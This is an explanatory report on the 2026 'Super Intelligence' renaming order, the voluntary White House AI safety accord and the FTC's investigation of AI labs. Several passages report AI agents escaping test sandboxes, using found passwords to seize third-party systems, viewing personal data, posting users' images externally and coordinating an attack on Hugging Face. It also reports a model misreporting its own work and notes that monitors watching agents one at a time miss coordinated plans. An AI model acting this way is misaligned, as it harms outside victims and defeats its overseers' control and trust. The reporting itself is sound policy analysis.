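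Mills reports that the order tells agencies to focus on spreading uses of the technology that help the economy and improve Americans' lives. This is the closest thing to an instruction about the technology itself. Mills mentions no money, deadline or program attached to it, and Wiley's lawyers did not include it among the key directives, so it is probably a statement of aims. Even if it is more than that, it concerns how agencies use AI and would not have helped or hindered OpenAI in releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

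The executive order required nothing of the six technology executives who signed the White House accord, a separate set of voluntary commitments, that day. A document that Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, can make the order seem to have done more. Stanciuc reports that its two pages carried the words "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence" and the signatures of Trump and the six executives, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI. An executive order needs only the president's signature. Williams links to the same post as the accord.

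### Kratsios's 60 days

Kratsios had until November 28 to submit his definition. It is unclear whether he did. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but he could have sent one to the president privately. The published summaries of the order mention no requirement that he release it.

According to Mills, Kratsios had to assess whether a definition of SI should modify, expand or supersede the existing definition of AI. If he kept the current scope and proposed only a new name, Congress would only be replacing one term with another in its statutes. A narrower definition, reserved for the most capable models, would fit the name better, but laws written for AI in general would then cover fewer systems unless Congress kept the old term alongside the new one.

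Wiley's lawyers say the laws at stake include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the authorizations for AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Anyone running a laboratory on a federal AI grant would have reason to read a new definition closely, though the definition would still need to pass Congress.

Wiley points to Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council for hints about what he might propose. In it, Kratsios described the technology's economic and scientific opportunities and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. Wiley thinks these points will probably be the foundation of the new definition. That seems a stretch, since they all concern what governments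 should do about the technology and don't help determine whether a system such as a spam filter counts as SI.

### From a speech to an order in a week

Trump introduced the name at the UN General Assembly on September 22. He said American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and vowed to encourage the technology instead of reining it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He complained that "artificial" made it sound fake.

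He then put the choice to his followers on Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc, who reports the figures, notes that the order cites no other consultation. The poll is weak evidence that the public wanted a change, because the voters were Trump's followers, he had already announced his preference, and keeping the old name was not an option.

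The White House gave a fuller reason when Trump signed the order a week after the speech. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". In Stanciuc's account, that term implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. According to Williams, the order itself says that the technology increasingly does more than imitate or automate particular aspects of human intelligence. Trump told reporters, "It's not artificial, we all agree on that."

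These are two separate arguments, and the one about copying is better. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, and that proposal did describe machines simulating intelligence. Many current systems do things that no person does, so a name that suggests imitation is arguably out of date.

Trump's argument depends on taking "artificial" to mean "fake". Researchers use the word to mean "made by people", as in artificial light, which is real light. In that sense, AI is still artificial however capable it becomes.

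Neither argument explains why the new name should include "super". If the problem is that the old name suggests imitation, "machine intelligence" would fix that without claiming anything about how intelligent the machines are. The case for "super" seems to be mostly promotional. Mills quotes the order on the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" and reports that Trump called the United States the world leader in Super Intelligence.

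### The order's meaning and the technical one

The new name already had another meaning. On the evening of the UN speech, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

The technical idea of an AI far beyond humans at nearly all intellectual work goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could build a better one, which could build a better one still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual word with his 2014 book of that name, which is largely about how people might lose control of such a system.

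Under the order, a spam filter is a "super intelligence" because it meets the definition in section 9401(3), even though it can do only one narrow job and so isn't a super intelligence in the technical sense.

Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra also count as SI under the order, along with every chatbot and route planner. Williams points out that nobody has built a superintelligence in the technical sense. The order did not bring the best models any closer to that, though how close they already are is debatable.

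A superintelligence in the technical sense might not count as SI under the order. The statutory definition covers systems that work toward "human-defined objectives", but much of the worry about superintelligence concerns a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. Read literally, the definition might not cover such a system. A court would probably avoid that result by looking to the objectives that people set when they trained or started the system. Still, Congress wrote the definition for ordinary software, and it fits superintelligence poorly.

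Members of Congress also used the term in its technical sense that week. On September 23, the day after the UN speech, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that leading progressives wanted to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies also envisioned a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

They plainly meant the word in its technical sense. In the order's sense, their ban would outlaw everything the new department oversees, including spam filters. A person could consistently support both that ban and a larger federal budget for SI, although the two positions would look like opposites in a headline.

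The order writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalized words, while researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one lowercase word. The spelling helps a little to tell the two terms apart, but they sound the same in speech, and newspapers don't use either form consistently.

### The objections

Critics have objected to the politics, the legal problems and the confusion, which is the easiest to demonstrate. Mills argues that the label conflates a theoretical future system with products now on sale. This matters most for safety. When a researcher warns that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, readers who learned the word from a federal website may think the warning is about a chatbot and find it silly.

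The political objection concerns timing. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Mills cites a sharper objection from Liam Lafferty, who founded a company that makes software for home-service businesses. Lafferty argues that the change risks turning a governance problem into a branding exercise, and that it draws attention away from accountability, privacy and security.

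The dates fit Politico's description. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had called for slower development the same month, and Trump had rejected the idea at the UN in the speech that introduced the name. It is harder to establish whether he chose the name to answer such calls, because he repeatedly gave his own reason for it.

"Super Intelligence" would also be an odd choice of term if the administration wanted to reassure the public that AI was ordinary software. People use the word when they warn of AI escaping human control, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence itself.

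Lawyers at Wiley raise a more measured, legal objection, warning that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards, and companies' own governance and compliance programs. For example, a firm might sell hiring software to a federal agency, an employer in Illinois and a bank in Germany. The agency may call the product SI in its next request for bids, while the state and European rules call it AI. The firm's lawyers would then have to check that a promise about one covers the other.

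For now that check is simple, because SI under the order covers whatever the federal statute defines as AI. The extra work is mostly clerical, and Mills expects it to fall on government contractors and on companies that work across borders. It would become a legal problem if Congress adopted a definition with a different scope, because the same software could then count as AI in Illinois but as neither AI nor SI under federal law.

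### The name in use by October

Agencies began to comply within days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term, Wiley reported on October 2. The abbreviation SI may cause particular trouble there because the institute also maintains the country's measurement standards, and SI has long stood for the International System of Units, the system of meters and kilograms.

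The White House was not fully consistent either. The web page with its fact sheet on dropping the old name had a menu item called "Lead the World in AI".

An official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, was online by mid-October. It applies the new name to programs begun under the old one. The Genesis Mission, a November 2025 project that brings 15 federal agencies together with companies and national laboratories, is now an "SI-for-Science initiative". A July 2025 policy on exporting American technology is listed as "The American SI Stack". The site also lists Trump's earlier AI orders as executive orders on Super Intelligence, although the new order did not change their wording.

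The site's main heading reads "America is in a race for *Super Intelligence*." The order's definition covers spam filters, which the country has had for decades, so a race for Super Intelligence in that sense would be strange. Further down, the site describes the race as one to build the largest SI "ecosystem" and set global standards, which makes sense as a claim about the AI industry in general. In the technical sense of the term, the heading commits the government to building a machine far more capable than any person. A visitor who reads only the heading can't tell which meaning is intended, and other governments may not be able to either.

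In early October, five days after signing the order, Trump reused the name for a group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced separately. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists three more officials as leaders alongside Clayton and reports that the group has no statutory authority.

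## What did AI companies promise at the White House?

On September 29, President Trump signed the order on terminology and, with six technology executives, an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor their frontier models, to have their own staff and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to put a board committee in charge of the results. The promises are voluntary and carry no penalties. No published account mentions a promise to hold back a model that fails its tests, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

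### How the accord came about

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the main author of the accord, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarized in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

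So the companies largely wrote their own rules in about a week. That may be why the accord describes in some detail who should check a model but leaves each company to decide what counts as safe.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI (or, in some accounts, of its owner, SpaceX) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sam Altman was due at OpenAI's DevDay that day.

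Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to Stan, though Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both came to the lunch. Both companies train their own models, and both had signed a similar set of promises under President Biden.

### Which document did Trump post?

The two signed pages that Trump posted on Truth Social were the accord, although Stanciuc reported that they carried the order's title.

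Mascellino describes the post as the two-page accord, one page of which is signatures, and says Trump signed the order separately. Stan also links to the post as the accord but calls it a one-page text, presumably not counting the signatures. These accounts fit Trump's own remark about the agreement between the companies, "I signed it as president", reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

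Stan gives the accord's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both accounts list the same companies and the same four commitments, so they almost certainly describe one document.

### The four commitments

In Mascellino's summary, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

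1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
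4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord works roughly like a restaurant's system for checking its refrigerators. The thermometers in the refrigerators are the controls. A manager checks that they work, an inspector hired by the restaurant checks them again, and the owners read both reports. The accord provides for the equivalent of each of these people, but it doesn't set the equivalent of a required temperature.

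The wording about hacking follows the summer's incidents. Three of the six signatories had disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Monitoring for this is difficult because a control that watches each agent separately could miss a plan spread across several. OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked Hugging Face in July, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*.

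The internal team would need enough authority to slow down its own company. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's account of the story, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and the appropriate security checks did not follow. Those executives might also have ignored an internal team that answered to them. The board committee is meant to prevent this by hearing from the team directly.

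How well a committee does that depends on who picks its members. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so even its formally independent directors need his support to keep their seats.

The promise of an outside auditor has the most obvious gap. The companies choose the auditors, and nobody has defined who qualifies. In *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* article about the accord's "giant loophole", Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the gap is real. American companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but AI auditing has no equivalent to the standards set by law for those audits or the public board that inspects the auditors.

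### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". In other words, the signatories ought to keep their promises, but the government can't punish them if they don't. Mascellino reports that Trump also said AI firms should police themselves, and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball found no enforcement mechanism either.

He went further when he said "It's almost like a constitution", which CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quoted in its headline. American courts enforce the Constitution, but no court will enforce the accord, even though Trump signed it. The comparison fits only the ceremony, where famous people signed a founding text.

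Trump did threaten criminals who misuse AI, but not companies that fail to hire an auditor. He expected people to use frontier models for good, and when they didn't, he said, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which confirmed its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic the next day.

A moral obligation can still have some force. Six well-known executives signed the promise in public, and a known breach would embarrass them. But the reports go to each company's own board, so the public might never learn of one.

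California could fine a company under SB 53 for ignoring the accord's controls if the company had written them into its published safety framework. The accord doesn't require companies to do that.

According to Mascellino, the accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* may be referring to this when it reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That report looks doubtful because, as Duball notes, Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

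### Would it have covered GPT-6.1 Astra?

The pledge would have more or less covered GPT-6.1's testing, since companies promised to monitor alignment as well as capabilities, and the model's two bad results came from alignment tests. The clause on entering technical systems in unintended ways is also close to what OpenAI calls scope authorization. No clause deals specifically with a model that misreports its own work, although a company could treat that as part of alignment.

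Withholding the model goes beyond anything in the published summaries. These refer to making sure that a company "remediates", or fixes, the problems it finds, which it can do after release. OpenAI could have launched GPT-6.1 in October, warned customers to double-check its reports, promised an update, and argued that it was keeping its promise. A board committee could insist on a delay, but the accord doesn't specify when it should. In September 2024, OpenAI had already given its board's safety committee the power to delay a release.

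The accord also does not appear to require a company to tell the government about a bad result. Officials get early access to some models under a separate voluntary framework, which the White House discussed with companies on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended that meeting, Nolan reported, so most of the accord's signatories knew the arrangement well. That framework covers models that could help attack computers, and it would not necessarily have alerted anyone to GPT-6.1's faults.

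### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Of the six companies in Trump's accord, all but xAI had made such promises before, to President Biden's administration. Seven companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

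At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

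On the choice OpenAI faced in September 2026, the older promises went further:

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes, with internal and external testers | Yes, for severe risks | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Withhold a model that fails | No explicit promise | Yes, if the company can't reduce severe risks enough | No promise reported |
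| Tell the government | Yes, share information on managing risks | Yes, share details that are unsuitable for publication, as appropriate | No promise reported |
| Outside auditor | External testing, with no auditor named | Outside evaluators, as appropriate | Yes |
| Board oversight | No | Internal accountability, with no board committee specified | Yes |

Even the Seoul promise would probably not have obliged OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, because it concerned severe risks.

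The 2023 promises had mixed results. After signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety nonprofit. A year after the promises, a White House spokesperson said she was grateful for the companies' progress, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. In the same article, Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at Berkeley, said that without comprehensive legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies follow through.

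In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the 2023 promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers counted only public disclosures, so a zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security, but it does mean that outsiders had no way to tell.

O'Brien and Miller already noted in their coverage of the 2023 announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold companies accountable. Trump's accord, three years later, has a clause on auditors but still doesn't specify who would do either.

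The Seoul promises had more effect. Most of the large American developers published a safety framework by the deadline of the February 2025 Paris summit, or soon after. California's SB 53 later made this voluntary promise a legal requirement. The other promises were harder to enforce. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the power under the Seoul text to rule on the dispute.

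### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of the accord made different arguments for it. Trump made a practical one, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. He also praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen. Speaker Johnson said that technology had overtaken the House's earlier proposals and that consensus on new ones was "elusive", Duball reported. A voluntary accord can start immediately, even if Congress can't agree.

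According to Open Magazine, Zuckerberg said people need to be able to trust that the technology works as intended, and that several layers of auditing and controls would help. He called the accord "a start". Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Amodei was more guarded, saying that AI had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them, but he too wanted the companies to work together to "win safely".

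Trump's argument is the weakest of these. Complexity makes AI models hard to inspect, but outsiders do inspect them. The UK's AI Security Institute had published its tests of GPT-6 Astra the day before. The accord also depends on outside auditors, who could not do their job if the models were too complex to inspect.

Huang is partly right, since a company can work on safety and capability at the same time. The two can still conflict over a launch date, as OpenAI had just shown.

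Critics doubt that companies will act on their good intentions while competing with each other. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers. He argued that the race leads to unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people. A company that delays a model loses sales to its rivals, but if it releases the model too early, some of the damage falls on outsiders, just as OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face, which had not chosen to take part.

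OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs accuse the company of violating a state computer-crime law, according to Duball, who cites *Wired*. They argue in the complaint that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI had argued for more than self-policing a few months earlier, in June. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* counted voluntary White House commitments as part of the existing safety system, but said the important choices should be "made through democratic processes". An agreement on rules between private companies and a president over lunch falls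 far short of that.

### The first deadlines

The accord had no timetable until December. The signatories had agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and in early December the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials led by Jay Clayton. Semafor reported the resulting deadlines on December 3, and the White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

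By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027, it is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines are still voluntary, and Stan points out that there is none for finishing the audits. The order is also a little odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An auditor who starts on New Year's Day may therefore have little to measure the controls against. That might be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but less so if companies choose auditors first and then write standards they already meet.

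It is too early to say whether the companies will meet the deadlines, since none had arrived when the White House published them. The roadmaps should be the easiest to check, because the companies have promised to announce them. A roadmap would go beyond the accord if it specified which test results would lead a company to refuse to release a model. It would then cover decisions like the one OpenAI made about GPT-6.1.

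## What is the FTC investigating, and what can it do?

The day after the White House accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with other AI companies that it did not name. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. The FTC can take a company to court, but it usually can't fine one for a first offense.

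The FTC has a plausible case over AI agents that broke into other people's systems during tests, but almost no case over GPT-6.1 Astra, because no consumer ever used the model.

### What the FTC has confirmed

The *New York Post* first reported the investigation on Wednesday, September 30. The FTC confirmed the same day that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation began in the summer, CBS News reported. An FTC spokesperson declined further comment, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026), an Associated Press story.

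*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation started before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. This probably refers to the attack on Hugging Face in July. If so, the FTC had been investigating for at least about two months when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, and the cancellation did not prompt the investigation.

Other details come from people whom the reporters did not name:

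- A senior FTC official said on September 30 that the agency would demand information and testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The official also said that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was worried about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, which made the matter more urgent. Both statements appear in Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.
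- A source told *The New York Times* that the FTC would "probably" examine whether rogue agents had harmed consumers, according to Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*.
- A person familiar with the investigation described the October demands to Axios and said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

The senior official was right about the demands, which OpenAI and Anthropic received two weeks later. In mid-October, testimony from executives was still only planned.

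Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. The Milwaukee Sun called it an enforcement action, which was premature because the FTC had accused nobody of breaking the law and can close an investigation without filing a case. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) noted on October 5 that neither CBS nor ABC had tied the investigation to any specific incident.

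### The October demands

On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a civil investigative demand, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A spokesperson confirmed this the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

A civil investigative demand is a formal order for documents, written answers or testimony. It works much like a subpoena, and journalists often call it one. The company can negotiate with FTC staff about what to hand over, or petition the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal judge to enforce it.

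Curi's source told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and called for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Anthropic's IPO prospectus listed the subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). The two descriptions mostly agree, but only Curi's source mentioned marketing, which would matter a great deal in a deception case because the FTC needs to show what a company told the public.

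By law, a demand must state the conduct under investigation and the legal provision it may have violated, so anyone who read OpenAI's copy could probably tell whether the FTC was asking about GPT-6.1. The agency normally keeps these documents confidential while it investigates. A petition to cancel a demand is public, however, which gives a company a reason to negotiate privately instead.

Anthropic also warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a prospectus, companies list almost any risk to their share price, so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic regards the FTC's demand as retaliation.

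A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, Curi reported. They sued under consumer protection laws, but the case is separate from the FTC's investigation.

### Earlier inquiries into OpenAI

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to file reports on how they do business. The agency uses these orders to study an industry and doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. By contrast, it issues a civil investigative demand when it is investigating a possible violation.

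In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand of about 20 pages, with questions about data security and false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. In September 2025 the agency used Section 6(b) to ask OpenAI and six other companies how they checked whether companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, harmed children.

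The 2023 investigation is a reason not to expect quick results. The FTC had announced no case from it two years later. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the agency review its Biden-era investigations for legal theories that would unduly burden AI innovation.

### Why the FTC wants documents from an evaluator

METR helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic later hired it to review incidents involving its own agents, according to Deutscher. METR may therefore hold logs, interview notes and drafts that neither company has published. FTC lawyers could compare those records with what the companies told the public. If METR had told a company that an incident was serious and the company then called it minor, that would be useful evidence of deception.

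Reports differ on whether METR is under suspicion. Capelouto and Gold count it among the organizations under investigation. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion article by Zweifel-Keegan for a privacy professionals' association, does too. The unnamed official's remarks fit the simpler explanation that METR is a witness. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information. It would also struggle to sue METR, because Section 5 generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofits.

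Curi's source said in mid-October that demands to third-party AI organizations would come later. Those demands could lead companies to show evaluators less, if they expect the evaluators' notes to end up with the FTC. That would be a problem for the White House accord, which relies on outsiders who can see what went wrong.

### Ferguson on tools and new laws

Until recently Ferguson was known for restraint on AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson argued that the FTC must prove substantial injury that people can't avoid. He thought the agency had no authority to punish a developer for making a general-purpose tool that customers could misuse. The FTC, with Ferguson as chairman, had cancelled the Rytr order by the end of 2025.

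He took a harder line on agents in September 2026. In an interview the week before the investigation became public, he suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test ends in a real hack, according to the Milwaukee Sun. At a Reuters event on September 25, he objected to describing agents as if they were human, which he sees as a way for companies to escape blame. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

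This is compatible with his view on Rytr. Rytr's customers would have posted any fake reviews, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves, and the agents got into real systems.

But the comparison with a tool leaves out the hard part of a case over a runaway agent, which is having to show that the developer was careless about containing it. If a gardener's robot mower goes through the neighbor's fence, for example, he can't blame the mower, but he didn't tell it to do that either. He is at fault only if he set the boundary badly.

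Ferguson wants to use existing law before adding to it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he would consider new powers only if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient, and even then he would not want Congress to listen only to the established companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in mid-September he already doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The companies wanted the exemptions so they could agree on limits to AI development.

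His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from new competitors. But a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would also need an antitrust exemption, because the law restricts what rivals may agree on.

Ferguson has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, Curi reported. OpenAI acted in line with that view when it withheld GPT-6.1.

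By October he was also co-chairing Trump's Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the group announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately. Ignoring the announcement would not itself violate the FTC Act.

### The tests for unfairness and deception

Congress set out the test for an unfair practice in section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The FTC has to show that:

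1. the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
3. benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

A gym that keeps charging people after they cancel would fail this test. The customers lose money, they have already done what they could to stop the charges, and only the gym benefits.

The test for deception comes from a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983. A company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. For example, a gym deceives consumers if it advertises a swimming pool it doesn't have.

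Neither test requires the FTC to prove bad intentions, so the FTC Act fits runaway agents better than hacking law does. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that week that the hacking statutes are poorly suited to agents, Zweifel-Keegan reported.

### An agent that breaks into someone else's system

The FTC has not published a legal theory for any of the AI incidents, so any account of how the two tests would apply is an interpretation. Anthropic's prospectus describes one example. During a cybersecurity test with an outside partner, a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet, and an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of a third party's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Almazora reports that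 four models got out of their test environments in this way, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours.

The second part of the unfairness standard is easy to meet here because the system's owner didn't know about the test and had no chance to opt out. It also doesn't matter that the victims weren't Anthropic's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for running a website where fraudsters created checks on strangers' bank accounts, even though the account holders had never dealt with the company.

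The third part also favors the FTC. The dispute would be over testing a model's hacking skills without reliable containment. Anthropic could correctly point out that testing these skills helps people defend against attacks, but a properly isolated test gives most of the same benefits.

The main dispute would be over the first part, substantial injury. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, and a brief view of one person's data is a small injury. The organization had to secure its system again, but an organization isn't a consumer in the ordinary sense, although the FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers. The agency's best answer is that the law also covers practices "likely to cause" injury, since an intruder with administrator control for hours could have done much worse, and that a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The FTC would have a stronger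 argument about Hugging Face if it could show that the agents had exposed users' information.

The FTC has long sued companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data, as the Milwaukee Sun notes. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the Wyndham hotel chain for weak security after hackers stole guests' payment details. Those cases involved outsiders breaking into a company's systems. The FTC would have to persuade a judge that the same reasoning applies when poor security lets a company's own AI agent escape and intrude on others.

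Deception would be harder to prove in this example because Anthropic hadn't told the victim anything. The FTC would have to rely on promises Anthropic made to its own customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates experiments.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times, Deutscher reported. The agents took the images from a training dataset that included prompts from consumer versions of ChatGPT. These incidents fit both tests better, because the people affected are ordinary consumers and the FTC can compare what happened to their images with OpenAI's privacy policy. OpenAI might reply that users could have avoided the harm by opting out of having their chats used for training. That argument seems weak, because someone who lets a company train on a photo doesn't expect it to appear on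 another website.

### A model that nobody used

The FTC has a much weaker case over GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's poor test results injured no consumers and, once OpenAI had cancelled the release, were unlikely to injure any. The unfairness claim therefore fails at the first step, which requires actual or likely injury. It would also contradict Ferguson's dissent in Rytr, where he rejected punishing a developer for harm that had not happened.

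A deception claim would be little stronger. OpenAI planned an October launch and then cancelled it, which is not deceptive if the plan was real. The FTC could ask whether the company gave its true reasons for cancelling. Even if OpenAI hadn't, the agency would have to show that the false explanation was likely to affect what consumers did.

If an agent built on GPT-6.1 had broken into a hospital during testing, the FTC could pursue that break-in like any other, because the victim's injury doesn't depend on whether the model later went on sale.

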